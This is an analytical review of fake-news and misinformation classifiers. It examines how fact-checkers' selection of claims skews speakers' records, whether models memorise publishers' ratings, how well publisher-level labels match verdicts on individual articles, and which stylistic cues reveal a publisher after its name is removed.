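In the senator's record, 67% of the statements are false, though only 5% of everything the senator says is false. A classifier that called every statement by the senator false would be right about 40 of the 60 checked statements, but only 50 of all 1,000. For this reason, *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* warns that a model that relies on the speaker's identity may fail even with speakers it has seen in training. A text-based model can also fail on unfamiliar topics and speakers, but it does not inherit this error from the record.

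The distortion depends on how much more likely fact-checkers are to examine a false statement than a true one. If they check a share *a* of the false statements and a share *b* of the true ones, then:

odds of "false" in the record = real odds × *a*/*b*

For the senator, *a* is 80% and *b* is about 2.1%, so *a*/*b* is 38. The real odds are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19, and multiplying by 38 gives 2 to 1.

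If *a*/*b* were the same for everyone, the records would exaggerate how often people say false things but still rank them correctly. However, it probably varies. Suppose a second senator also makes 50 false statements in 1,000 but gets less attention, and fact-checkers examine only 10 of the false statements and 20 of the true ones. That senator's record is 33% false. The two senators are equally truthful, but one appears twice as unreliable as the other.

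Bohac's case shows how arbitrary the choice can be. Ashford-Grooms explains that a reader sent PolitiFact the mailer, which opened with "Honesty matters, especially in politics", and that campaign literature full of such words tends to catch the staff's attention. Bohac's entire credit history in LIAR, a single "false" rating, came from that tip.

Whether selection makes a speaker's record misleading depends on where people use the classifier. If a fact-checking organisation uses it only on claims its staff have already selected, those claims were chosen in the same way as the training data. Two-thirds of the first senator's checked claims really are false, so a tool used in that setting is right to start from that figure. The selection argument applies fully to a tool that scans everything a politician says, or every post on a social network.

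The reply also assumes that the selection of claims stays the same, which it may not. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* introduces LIAR-New, a newer set of PolitiFact claims, mostly from October 2021 to November 2022. Only 48 of its 1,957 statements (2.5%) are rated "true", compared with 16% in LIAR. "False" and "pants on fire" together make up 73%, compared with 28%. Part of this gap may come from how Wang sampled LIAR, which the same paper says was done to keep the ratings fairly balanced. But a speaker's record from one mix of claims can be a poor guide to their ratings in another, even with the same fact-checkers.

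## Do classifiers memorise publishers when articles inherit their publisher's rating?

Classifiers can memorise publishers' ratings without any source field, because they can learn to recognise a publisher from the text of its articles. In the most direct experiment, a language model learned ratings that researchers had assigned to publishers at random, and it predicted them correctly for 95% of new articles. It is harder to tell how far models rely on memory when the ratings are real. In the two main studies, accuracy fell by 9 to 17 percentage points on publishers missing from the training data but stayed well above chance.

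### Testing on unseen publishers

Zhou and colleagues included the random ratings in a study that used articles from NELA-GT-2018 and the newer publisher ratings from NELA-GT-2019. They sampled equal numbers of reliable and unreliable articles, so guessing would score 50%.

Zhou and colleagues compared two types of model. The first, logistic regression, learns a weight for each word and ignores word order. They gave it only the headlines. The second, RoBERTa, is a language model already trained on a large amount of general text. They trained it further on the news data, once with headlines alone and once with headlines and articles, cutting off the text after 512 tokens (words or parts of words).

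They tested each model with a random split and with five source-disjoint splits:

| Model and input | Random split | Unseen publishers, average of five | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, headline | 77.45% | 67.18% | 4.13 |
| RoBERTa, headline | 85.22% | 70.40% | 4.28 |
| RoBERTa, headline and article | 96.94% | 80.36% | 11.91 |

With the full text, RoBERTa classified about 97% of articles correctly when their publishers appeared in the training data and 80.36% when they didn't. The second figure is a rough average of five runs that ranged from under 60% to over 90%, so its 95% confidence interval would be about 66% to 95%. The headline-only models varied much less between runs, so their drops of 10 and 15 points are firmer evidence even though they are smaller.

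The headlines from unseen publishers that RoBERTa misclassified were mostly political, while those it classified correctly had many words about sport. That is unfortunate, since people have the most reason to want a fake-news classifier for political news.

### Shuffling the ratings

To find out how much a model could achieve by memory alone, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the ratings among the publishers, so the BBC might become "unreliable" and the Daily Mail "reliable". Each article then took its publisher's new rating. All the BBC's articles still had the same label, but it had nothing to do with the BBC's reliability. The researchers trained the models on these labels and tested them with a random split, so the test articles were new but came from publishers that also appeared in the training data.

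A classifier that judged reliability perfectly would score about 50% on this test. It could do much better only by identifying an article's publisher, or at least the group of publishers the article resembles, and applying the rating that went with them in training.

RoBERTa scored 95.04% with headlines and articles, less than two points below its score with the real ratings. With headlines alone, RoBERTa scored 74.37% and logistic regression 66.29%. Headlines evidently contain some information about their publisher, and full articles usually contain enough to identify the publisher's rating.

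The experiment shows that RoBERTa can memorise publishers when there is nothing else to learn. It doesn't prove Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that models trained on the real ratings were also "just memorizing the site identities". Publishers with the same real rating may share a tone, a vocabulary or a set of favourite subjects, and a network could learn those common traits and memorise only the publishers that lack them.

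The other results suggest the models did learn some common traits. Both headline-only models scored about 11 points lower with shuffled ratings than with real ones, so the real ratings must have been easier to learn. RoBERTa averaged 80% on unseen publishers, whereas a model that had only memorised ratings would score about 50%.

These common traits needn't be signs of reliability. If most unreliable publishers in the training data support the same politicians, a model can learn to recognise that support. It will then do well on new publishers with the same politics and badly on the rest.

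### Are similar publishers easier to classify?

Zhou and colleagues suspected that RoBERTa did best on new publishers that resembled familiar ones with the same rating. They represented each publisher by the numbers that RoBERTa computes for its articles just before choosing a label, and calculated a score for each unseen publisher *s*:

similarity(*s*) = (distance to the nearest training publisher with the opposite rating) / (distance to the nearest training publisher with the same rating)

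A score above 1 means the closest match in the training data has the same rating as *s*. The comparison covered the ten publishers that RoBERTa classified best and the ten it classified worst, excluding publishers with fewer than 100 articles. With straight-line distance, the best ten averaged 11.59 and the worst ten 5.79. The best ten also scored about twice as high as the worst ten, or more, on three other distance measures.

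This evidence is weaker than it seems because the comparison is partly circular. Training on the ratings teaches RoBERTa to give similar numbers to articles with the same label, and it then uses those numbers to pick a label. Any new publisher it classifies correctly will therefore tend to end up near training publishers with the same rating, whether the model has learned house styles or real signs of reliability. Measuring similarity with a model that wasn't trained on the ratings would avoid this problem.

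The worst ten averaged far above 1, which is also odd. If they failed because they looked like publishers with the opposite rating, their scores should mostly be below 1. A few very high scores could have pulled the average up. Zhou and colleagues also tried training a model to reduce these distances directly, but it did not do significantly better on new publishers.

### Other reasons for the drop

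New publishers have their own subjects and styles, so even a model that had memorised nothing would probably lose some accuracy on them. The loss is harder to interpret when a study trains on one dataset and tests on another. *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection* (Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve methods on ten datasets and warned that such a comparison cannot separate the effects of topic, time, source and labelling rules. A source-disjoint split within NELA is easier to interpret because the labelling rules and the period stay the same, but the topic still changes with the publisher.

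A change of topic alone can considerably reduce a classifier's performance. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) used ISOT, a dataset in which all the real articles come from the news agency Reuters and the fake ones from a variety of websites. Verma trained models on one group of topics, such as American politics, and tested them on others, such as world news. Reuters wrote all the real articles in both groups, so recognising Reuters should have worked equally well in the test. But a simple word-based model lost 5.2 points of average precision, a measure of how well it ranks fake articles above real ones, and DistilBERT, a small language model, lost 12.9 points.

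In the NELA results, too, RoBERTa lost more performance than logistic regression did. The more powerful model may well have memorised more publishers, but the larger loss doesn't prove it. Verma's results show that a language model can lose more than a simple one when the topics change, even if half the articles still come from the same publisher.

The ordinary turnover of news stories probably explains little of the drop in performance on new publishers. Zhou and colleagues had worried that a model might memorise the label of one article about an event and reuse it for others, since more than 60 outlets published over 100 articles about the trade deal between the United States, Canada and Mexico in two days of October 2018. They trained models on the 2018 articles, tested them on each month of 2019, and found no clear decline as the gap grew. Verma also found almost no loss between earlier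 and later articles in ISOT. However, neither test covers a change as large as the arrival of COVID-19.

The shuffled ratings and the source-disjoint splits show that a high score on a random split is very poor evidence that a model can judge reliability. A model can score 95% from memory alone, and RoBERTa scored 97% with real ratings. The 80% score on source-disjoint splits is a better guide to performance on a new publisher, although an imprecise one. The two experiments can't show how much of the 17-point drop came from memorised ratings and how much from unfamiliar topics and styles.

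A variation on the shuffling experiment could help answer that. A researcher could reverse the ratings of a few publishers in the training data and leave the rest unchanged. If the model then gave new articles by those publishers the reversed rating, it would be recalling what it had learned about the publisher, even though the traits common to the other publishers would suggest the original rating.

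### A simple model catches up

In 2022, Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers repeated the comparison of splits in *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, using NELA-GT-2019, which has 260 publishers rather than 194. They trained on 10,000 articles, again half reliable and half unreliable, after finding that ten times as many made little difference. They compared DistilBERT with a simple baseline, a logistic regression on single words and two- or three-word sequences. Both models used the headline and the article.

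Logistic regression scored 83.75% and DistilBERT 91.32% on a random split, but they scored 74.48% and 75.40% on unseen publishers. DistilBERT's lead fell from 7.6 points to less than one, so what it had learned from the training publishers beyond what logistic regression had learned was almost no help with new ones. It also became less likely to label articles unreliable. It identified 91% of the unreliable articles in the random split but only 65% of those from new publishers, where logistic regression identified 72%.

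Among the earlier study's headline-only models, RoBERTa's lead over logistic regression similarly fell from 7.8 points to 3.2. However, Bašić and colleagues report only one source-disjoint split, and the result could easily have been several points higher or lower with other publishers. Their near-tie is therefore a reason to include a simple baseline, but it does not show that language models have no advantage on new publishers. RoBERTa gained 11.7 points on the random split from reading the article as well as the headline, and it kept most of that gain, 10.0 points, on unseen publishers.

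Bašić and colleagues also found several publishers' names among the words that mattered most to logistic regression, which gives the classifier an obvious way to memorise publishers.

Simple models are also useful for checking a dataset for bias before anyone builds a larger model. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing a word-counting model with a state-of-the-art one and looking at the words the simpler model relies on. If the gap in performance is small and the words have no sensible connection to reliability, the dataset may be biased. They tested this on r/Fakeddit, a collection of about a million Reddit posts labelled according to where they were posted. Logistic regression on word counts scored 86.91%, slightly above the 86.44% that the dataset's creators had reported for BERT, a language model closely related to RoBERTa. One of the strongest signs of a reliable post was "psbattle",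 a tag from a forum for photo-editing contests.

This check would not have exposed the problem in NELA, where RoBERTa comfortably beat logistic regression on the random split. That result makes the task look difficult and RoBERTa look good at it, but RoBERTa was also better at recognising publishers, which takes more than a few telltale words. Detecting the problem requires a source-disjoint split.

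### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still find lower scores on new material, but few of them isolate the publisher's effect. Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, trained BERT on NELA-GT-2019. The model had an F1 score of 0.787 on other articles from the same edition and 0.613 on the 2020 edition. They meant to test the effect of the change in collection period, but the 2020 edition also has 519 publishers rather than 261, so many of them must have been new to the model.

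The balance of labels also changed, from about 22% unreliable among the 2019 articles they used to 52% in 2020. Such a change can greatly affect F1. In Verma's topic test, the word-based model's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81, but only to 0.94 when the test articles had the original balance. The 17-point drop between the two NELA editions may therefore be due as much to the change in label balance as to the publishers or the year.

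Kishi and colleagues also have the best evidence that models learn something general from publisher ratings. They trained BERT on each of three smaller fake-news datasets and tested it on the others, then repeated this with NELA articles and their ratings added to the training data. The addition raised F1 on the unfamiliar datasets by 27 points on average. Adding the articles without their ratings often helped less and sometimes made results worse, so the benefit came at least partly from the ratings.

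Some of that gain could still come from recognising publishers that appear in more than one dataset. Reuters wrote all the real articles in ISOT, so a model that had learned from NELA what Reuters articles look like would do very well there, and BERT trained only on NELA scored 0.961. FakeNewsNet is a better test because it has article-level labels and is largely about entertainment, whereas NELA is mainly political. BERT trained on NELA scored 0.600 on FakeNewsNet, compared with about 0.43 for always answering "real" and 0.768 for training on FakeNewsNet itself. That result is modest, but it is hard to explain by memorised publishers alone unless the two datasets share many publishers.

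*Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2026) provides little evidence that classifiers memorise publishers, despite a large drop in accuracy on new sources. It reports that a text-only model detected propaganda with 79.45% accuracy on a random split and 20.54% on sources absent from training. A second model, which also used an article's genre, topic and persuasion techniques, scored 79.45% on the new sources. But the text-only model would get the same figures by calling every article propaganda in the first test and none in the second. It therefore seems to have learned nothing, even on the random split, that could fail to carry over to new sources. The second model's F1 is also almost exactly what it would get by calling every article propaganda. The collection has only five propaganda sources, so a single unusual one could have decided the outcome.

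In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2025) trained and tested a billion-parameter language model using a source-disjoint split, and wrote that this "ensures the model learns content-level features". The split can't ensure that, because the training data is still just as easy to memorise. A model may still learn the rating of every training publisher, even though those ratings won't help it classify articles from the test publishers.

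They did not report a random split for comparison, so their results don't show how much recognising sources would have helped. Their labels are also unusual because they multiplied each source's rating by a factor for damage they had deliberately done to the text, such as 0.4 for swapping words for their opposites or 0.7 for inserting nonsense words. Most of the original ratings were between 0.8 and 1, so much of the variation in the labels came from the damage, which a model can detect without any information about the source.

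### Rating the publisher instead of the article

Zhou and colleagues also tested their models on whole publishers, rating each unseen publisher by a vote among the predictions for its articles. The baseline is 69.29%, because one of the two ratings was more common among publishers even though the articles were evenly balanced. Logistic regression scored 79.28%, RoBERTa with headlines 87.83%, and RoBERTa with headlines and articles 85.14%. All three beat the baseline, but by only 10 to 19 points.

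Voting should have worked better than this if the errors were random. A model that classifies about 80% of articles correctly would then almost never get most of a publisher's articles wrong if the publisher had a hundred. RoBERTa did worse with publishers that had fewer than 100 articles, as expected, but it also misclassified a surprising number with more than 1,000. It must have been consistently wrong about certain publishers. Perhaps it confused their style with that of publishers with the opposite rating, or perhaps the rating described most of their articles poorly.

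Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, used a different method that leaves much less room for memorising publishers. They had a language model, Llama 3.3-70B, check each article against Google search results and look for propaganda, political bias and misleading headlines. A small decision tree then predicted whether a publisher's credibility was low, medium or high from only five numbers that summarised those judgements, such as the share of articles that were factual, with more weight given to recent articles. The tree had no access to the text, so it could not learn any publisher's style.

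They trained the tree on about 240 publishers and tested it on 60 others, all with articles from after Llama's release. It rated 55 of the 60 (92%) correctly, compared with a third expected from guessing. GPT-5.5 scored 55.7% when rating the same publishers from its own knowledge, but this was a weak baseline because half of them had not existed when the models were released.

Llama might have recognised well-known publishers from their articles and judged the articles by their publisher. To check, Eldifrawi and colleagues asked it to name the 60 publishers from the article texts, and it could not. The Google searches could still leak the publisher's name, because a search about an article can return the article itself with that name attached. Repeating the test with the publisher's own pages removed from the search results would show whether this affected the results.

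## How often does a publisher's rating match the truth of its articles?

The Daily Mail's report that Roy Moore was suing Sacha Baron Cohen was accurate, but its label, which comes from the publisher's rating, is "unreliable". A classifier is therefore marked correct if it predicts "unreliable" for this article, even though the right judgement is "reliable".

A source-disjoint split prevents a classifier from using memorised ratings of the test publishers, but each test article is still labelled with its publisher's rating. A classifier could predict every label correctly and still be wrong about every article that doesn't match its publisher's rating. In a sample of American political news, the ratings matched the articles about half the time.

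### Checking the articles one by one

That figure comes from Park, Mergerson and colleagues (2023), in *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*. They started with articles from NELA-GT-2018 whose publishers had a credibility rating from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess news websites, and a political classification from BuzzFeed. After removing satire and publishers focused outside the United States, they drew 250 political articles for each combination of left or right and credible or not credible. All 1,000 were from the first ten days of February 2018.

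A journalism professor and two doctoral students, one of them a former fact-checker, practised rating articles together over four rounds. The students then divided the articles between them and checked the claims against fact-checking websites, primary sources such as videos of speeches, and coverage by several reputable publishers. They rated an article "mostly true" only if all its significant details were accurate. If even one major claim or the headline was misleading, they rated it a mix of true and false.

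They dropped 93 articles that weren't about American politics, 104 that were politically neutral and 97 that they couldn't verify. Of the remaining 706, they rated 516 mostly true, 169 mixed and 21 mostly false. Park and colleagues counted both the mixed and the mostly false articles as "fake".

These verdicts are open to dispute. In a trial on 110 articles, the coders' agreement was 0.73 for credibility and 0.91 for political leaning, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Park and colleagues hid the publisher's name when coders judged political leaning, but don't mention doing so for credibility. A coder who knew that an article was from the conspiracy site Infowars may have read it more sceptically, which would make the publisher ratings look more accurate than they are.

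### What the 51% measures

Park and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on 662 articles. They left out 44 from CNN and NPR, which BuzzFeed had classified as centrist.

| NewsGuard's rating of the publisher | Articles coded true | Articles coded fake | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 222 | 72 | 24% |
| Not credible | 250 | 118 | 32% |

The labels match for 340 of the 662 articles (51%), made up of 222 true articles from credible publishers and 118 fake ones from publishers that aren't credible. Including CNN and NPR would raise the share to 54%, because both have good ratings and the coders found all 44 of their articles true.

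In a Rutgers University statement, study co-author Lauren Feldman called labelling by source "as bad an idea as just flipping a coin". A coin would match the coders' verdicts about as often as the ratings do, and calling every article true would match 71% of them. Articles from publishers with bad ratings were somewhat more likely to be fake, so the ratings contain a little information, but Cohen's kappa is only 0.07, barely above chance agreement.

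Even that weak relationship depends on a few of the 16 publishers. Palmer Report and FrontPage Magazine account for 65 of the 118 fake articles from publishers with bad ratings. Without those two, the share of fake articles in that group would be 19%, which is lower than in the group with good ratings. NewsBusters has a good rating, but the coders found 32 of its 79 articles fake.

The 51% is not an estimate for news in general, because Park and colleagues chose similar numbers of articles from publishers with good and bad ratings. The match rate was 76% for the first group and 32% for the second, so for any other mixture it would be:

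match rate = *q* × 76% + (1 − *q*) × 32%

*q* is the share of articles from publishers with good ratings. If *q* were 90%, the match rate would be 71%. It would probably be higher in a collection with more mainstream publishers, because this sample consists almost entirely of partisan publishers and excludes their neutral articles.

The match rate also depends on the definition of "fake". If only the 21 mostly false articles counted as fake, the rate would fall to between 41% and 48%, depending on which publishers those articles came from. The bad ratings would then be wrong for nearly every article they covered.

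NewsGuard's ratings of the publishers may still be sound. The coders found 64 of Bipartisan Report's 76 articles true and the other 12 fake. A publisher that misleads its readers in about one article out of six may well deserve a bad rating, even though the rating is little help in identifying which articles are fake.

Eldifrawi and colleagues had the same difficulty in reverse when they predicted each publisher's rating from verdicts on its articles. Their dataset had only one Fox News article, which was factual and unbiased, so their model predicted that Fox News was highly credible. Media Bias/Fact Check gives it a low rating. The model made no such errors for publishers with at least eight articles.

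### A perfect score and a coin flip

The match rate limits what a classifier can achieve by recognising publishers. Suppose a model does nothing else, and predicts the publisher's rating *r*(*s*) for every article. Its accuracy depends on which labels the researcher uses to score it:

- Against publisher-level labels, it is P(*r*(*s*) = *r*(*s*)) = 100%.
- Against article-level labels, it is P(*r*(*s*) = *y*) = *m*, where *y* is the verdict on the article and *m* is the match rate.

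On Park and colleagues' sample of 662 articles, a model that predicts each publisher's rating would get all 662 right when scored against those ratings and 340 right when scored against labels for the individual articles. Its 322 errors would be the articles that go against their publisher's rating, so it helps to score those articles separately.

Conversely, a fact-checking model that agreed with the coders about every article would score only 51% against the publisher-level labels. A researcher who used those labels to choose between the two models would pick the one that had not assessed whether any article was true.

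Most classifiers fall somewhere in between. Suppose that a model predicts a share *p* of the publisher-level labels correctly, and that its errors are unrelated to whether the rating matches the article. It is then right about an article if it predicts a rating that matches or misses one that doesn't, so:

accuracy on articles = *pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)

With a match rate of 51.4%, raising *p* from 80% to 97%, roughly the gap between RoBERTa's two scores on NELA, would increase accuracy on the articles from 50.8% to 51.3%. With a match rate of 90%, the same change would increase accuracy from 74% to 88%. Better scores on publisher-level labels could therefore mean much higher accuracy on the articles or almost no improvement, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

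A real model's errors may be related to the truth. If the model has learned some signs of falsehood, it might disagree with the publisher's rating mainly where the rating is wrong. It would then do better than the formula predicts, but detecting this would require article-level labels.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning articles

Park and colleagues also trained a classifier on the article-level labels, to see whether it worked equally well across the political spectrum. They used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and gave it features such as the number of question marks, emotional words and words about political identity. They averaged the results over 100 random splits.

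The classifier was right 74.5% of the time. An earlier study by some of the same researchers used the same features and algorithm with publisher-level labels and reported 87.85% accuracy. Park and colleagues suggest that the earlier task was easier because a model could take a shortcut by identifying the publisher. That is plausible, but the earlier study also used a much larger collection of articles, which could explain some of the difference.

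The classifier's 74.5% accuracy is barely better than always choosing the more common label. Park and colleagues put that baseline at 58.9%, but their figure seems to come from a table that swaps the true and fake counts for right-leaning articles. Of the 706 articles, 516 are true, so the baseline should be about 73%.

This also changes what the political result means. Accuracy was 81.5% on left-leaning articles and 65.9% on right-leaning ones, a gap of 15.6 points that Park and colleagues treat as evidence of bias. But the coders rated 80% of the left-leaning articles true and 64% of the right-leaning ones, so a program that called everything true would have an accuracy gap of 16 points. The classifier probably did something close to that, since the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning articles it called credible differed by only 3 points.

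Editing the features to make the two political groups look more alike reduced the accuracy gap between them to 2.4 points and raised overall accuracy slightly, to 75.2%. Given these figures, accuracy on left-leaning articles must have fallen to about 75%, below the 80% that could be reached by calling them all true. This result is fairer only if equal accuracy is the right goal when one group has more fake articles than the other.

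The choice of labels also affected the fairness audit. The earlier study, which used publisher-level labels, found the largest political disparities in how often the classifier called articles credible, rather than in its accuracy, and a different correction worked best. An audit based on ratings of publishers can therefore lead researchers to fix a different problem from the one they would find by checking individual articles.

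Counting article by article from Park and colleagues' list of publishers, the ratings match the coders' verdicts for 55% of articles from left-leaning publishers and 48% from right-leaning ones. Park and colleagues write that the mismatch was much worse for left-leaning articles. This is true of the totals, where opposite errors cancel out. The publisher-level labels made 210 articles both left-leaning and fake, whereas the coders found only 78. Political leaning was much easier to infer from the publisher, since BuzzFeed's classification agreed with the coders on 95% of the articles.

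### An earlier test

Torabi Asr and Taboada had already asked in *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection* (2018) whether a classifier trained on publishers' reputations could judge individual articles. To test this, they needed full articles that had been rated individually, but these were scarce.

Links in a BuzzFeed study of Facebook posts about the 2016 American election led to 1,380 articles. Experts had already rated them all, 1,090 as mostly true. The second source was Snopes, a fact-checking website. Scraping its archive and pairing each verdict with the articles linked on the same page gave roughly 4,000 pairs.

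Annotators read a random sample of 312 of the linked articles and found that only 145 supported the claim that Snopes had checked. Another 125 gave background, and most of the rest were irrelevant. The first two annotators disagreed about almost half the sample, so a third annotator had to decide. Collecting article-level labels automatically can evidently introduce errors of its own, because a verdict on a claim may be attached to an article that doesn't make that claim.

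Torabi Asr and Taboada trained a support vector machine on about 20,000 articles from eight sources. An earlier team had labelled each article as trusted, satire, hoax or propaganda according to its publisher. The model's F1 score was 0.96 on the development data and 0.75 on test articles from other websites.

The classifier did much worse on the individually checked articles. It labeled mostly true BuzzFeed articles "trusted" only negligibly more often than mostly false ones, and its most common label for every category was "hoax". It did better on the Snopes articles, where it assigned "hoax" and "propaganda" more often to articles with false verdicts. Torabi Asr and Taboada think the range of topics explains the difference. The BuzzFeed articles were all about one election, whereas the Snopes articles covered many subjects, some typical of disreputable publishers.

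The classifier's answers were significantly correlated with the verdicts in both collections, so what it had learned about reputation had some value, but Torabi Asr and Taboada concluded that it was not enough to judge most articles. Park and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that publisher-level and article-level labels match poorly, but Torabi Asr and Taboada tested a classifier's predictions and never calculated how often the labels matched. They later released their articles through a repository, MisInfoText, described in *Big Data and quality data for fake news and misinformation detection*.

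### Can the ratings still help with training?

Publisher-level labels can be too inaccurate for testing a model but still useful for training it. A researcher could first train a model on hundreds of thousands of these labels, then refine it on a few thousand checked articles.

Kishi and colleagues got a 27-point gain on unfamiliar datasets by adding NELA's ratings, which partly supports this. But the ratings lowered F1 by an average of 0.7 points when the test articles came from the same dataset as the checked training articles. On FakeNewsNet, for example, F1 fell from 0.768 to 0.756.

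Much of the gain came from models whose original training data was very poor. BERT trained on ISOT alone scored 0.224 on FakeNewsNet. Adding NELA raised this to 0.589, slightly less than BERT scored with NELA alone, so the ISOT articles contributed nothing. The ratings therefore seem most useful to someone who has no checked articles like the ones they want to classify.

Kishi and colleagues trained on both kinds of label together and did not test training on the ratings first. NELA supplied 407,970 training articles and FakeNewsNet only 15,000, so the ratings may have outweighed the better labels. Training on the ratings first and the checked articles afterwards might avoid the small loss.

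Adding more articles from the same publishers will not necessarily fix the errors in the ratings. Random errors tend to average out in a large dataset, but every accurate Daily Mail article has the same wrong label, so adding thousands more repeats the mistake. Adding publishers is likely to help more.

Another option is to correct the labels before relying on them. In *Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse*, Sharma, Ferrara and Liu (2022) gave tweets provisional labels based on the news publishers they linked to. They found that these labels correlated overall with fact-checkers' verdicts, and used a general misinformation detector and the tweets' social context to find and correct the mistakes. Correction matters even more for tweets than for articles, since someone may link to a false story to criticise it.

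Language models make it easy to replace publisher ratings with labels for individual articles, but those labels may still depend on the publisher. *FakeWatch* (2024) used GPT-4 to give initial labels to articles from NELA-GT-2022 and Google's news feeds. One of its labelling criteria, "source credibility", called for closer scrutiny of articles from publishers with a history of inaccuracies. If GPT-4 followed this criterion, the new labels partly reflect the publisher's reputation.

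Some researchers have a good reason to keep publisher ratings as they are. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of how the social network X recommends posts, labels tweets by the publishers they link to. It says these labels measure the publisher's credibility, not the truth of the tweet, and points out that no verdict on a tweet's claim exists when X first recommends the tweet.

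## Does removing the source field remove the source?

Deleting the source field usually doesn't hide the publisher, because articles still contain datelines, newsletter notices and wording that differ between publishers. Researchers have had partial success training models to ignore these traces, but measured accuracy dropped sharply.

ISOT, the dataset in which Reuters wrote all the real articles, is an extreme example. It has 21,417 real articles and 23,481 fake ones, which come from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma found that the real articles have only two subject tags, "politicsNews" and "worldnews", while the fake ones have six others, such as "left-news" and "Government News". A classifier given only the tag labeled every test article correctly.

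*FakeSwarm* (2023), which presents a fake-news detector, misses this. It lists the same tags but calls the two sets "mutually inclusive" and concludes that they can't help a classifier. It does report that texts beginning with "Reuters" were always real. The researchers deleted this source information from every article to make the dataset "as objective and unbiased as possible".

### What remains after deleting "Reuters"

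Deleting the source's name makes little difference to a classifier's score on ISOT. The tag "(Reuters)" appears in 99.2% of the dataset's real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, but when Verma removed the agency's name, the F1 score of a logistic regression fell only from 0.994 to 0.989. ISOT also contains thousands of duplicates, and in an ordinary random split 19% of the test articles appear word for word in the training data. Removing the duplicates as well lowered the score to 0.981.

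Verma then deleted the 1,000 single words the model relied on most, and the model still scored 0.926, compared with about 0.63 for always answering "fake". The strongest signs of a real article included "said" and the days of the week, which Reuters routinely puts in its reports. Signs of a fake one included "video", "featured image" and "getty images", the credit line of a photo agency. Most of these words reflect how a publisher writes or lays out its pages, and there are far too many to delete one at a time.

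Some of them might also be signs of truth, but we can't tell from ISOT. It has no false articles from Reuters and no true ones from the flagged websites, so a model that recognises Reuters and a model that recognises truth would label its articles identically. When Verma tested ISOT-trained models on LIAR, they ranked a false claim above a true one only 54 to 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. However, LIAR's claims are much shorter than news articles, and that difference alone could explain the poor results.

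Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, kept the publisher's style and changed the facts. They rebuilt a published detector, trained it on ISOT, and gave it 100 new excerpts each from Reuters and the New York Times. It correctly called 73% of the Reuters excerpts and 67% of the New York Times ones true. They then altered names, verbs or statistics in half of the excerpts to make them false, and accuracy on the mixed sets fell to about 50%. The detector called 71% of the unaltered New York Times excerpts true, and 74% of the altered ones. (The error rates they give for Reuters don't fit their accuracy figures, so the New York Times result is safer to use.)

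The detector clearly wasn't checking facts, but no model given only the text could be expected to detect a changed statistic. The experiment is less convincing as evidence that the detector relied on house style. A detector that had learned to recognise Reuters should have done much better on Reuters than on the New York Times, but the six-point difference was not statistically significant.

### Finding the cues

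*Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics* (Chun, Choi and Kwon, 2025) is the most detailed study of such traces. Its models predict whether an article leans left, centre or right, not whether it is true. The study is still relevant to fake news because almost every article's label matches its publisher's overall rating, much as in the NELA datasets.

The articles come from a collection of 34,737 that Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, took from AllSides, a website that rates the political leaning of news. Chun and colleagues say the labels were copied from each article's publisher. Baly and colleagues say the articles were judged individually, but only 1,080 (3.11%) have a label that differs from their publisher's, so the two descriptions are nearly equivalent in practice. Leaning is also more subjective than truth. *The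 explanation makes sense* (2026), which copies AllSides's publisher ratings onto articles, treats them as "reference conventions rather than objective ground truth".

Baly and colleagues removed the names of authors and publishers from the text, then trained BERT to predict which of 73 publishers each article came from. It was right for 80% of articles. Always guessing the most common publisher would have been right for 10%.

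Chun and colleagues investigated what in an article reveals its publisher. After removing duplicates and very long or very short articles, they had 27,327 articles. They trained a network to identify the publisher, using only publishers with at least 100 articles, and it reached 84% accuracy. To find the sentence that contributed most to the network's answer for each article, they multiplied the numbers representing each sentence by the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in those numbers. They deleted that sentence and repeated the process until the network's probability for the correct publisher fell below 10%.

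This produced a list of revealing sentences for each publisher. A clustering program sorted them into groups with similar wording, about 18 per publisher. Some of the cues would be obvious to any reader, but others are easy to overlook:

| Type of cue | Example | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | "You can unsubscribe at any time." | Politico |
| Whole sentence | A request to prove that you are not a robot | New York Times |
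| Template | "Update at", followed by a time | NPR |
| Template | A city's name at the start of the article | USA Today |
| Punctuation | Two dashes in a row | Fox News |
| Capital letters | "On" and "To" with capitals | NPR |
| Form of address | "Mr." | New York Times, Washington Times |

Researchers can delete whole sentences and templates that identify a publisher if they are patient. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), a study of news coverage, describes reading articles one publisher at a time and keeping three lists of recurring phrases: those that marked where the real article began, those that marked where it ended, and stray text to cut from the middle. That approach doesn't work for punctuation or a preference for "Mr.", and Chun and colleagues consider it impossible to find and remove every such cue.

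A single cue doesn't always reveal a publisher's political leaning. "Mr." is distinctive of both the New York Times, which AllSides places on the left, and the Washington Times, which it places on the right, so a model would have to combine "Mr." with other information to predict the leaning.

### Do the models use the cues?

Chun and colleagues trained six models to predict leaning and then tested them with a probe, a small classifier trained on a frozen model's internal representation to see what information it holds. They replaced each model's last layer with a new one and trained only that layer to name the publisher:

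| Model | Leaning correct | Publisher correct (probe) |
|---|---|---|
| HLSTM | 78% | 54% |
| HAN | 83% | 60% |
| Graph network | 82% | 55% |
| Transformer over sentences | 78% | 64% |
| BERT | 83% | 73% |
| RoBERTa | 87% | 78% |

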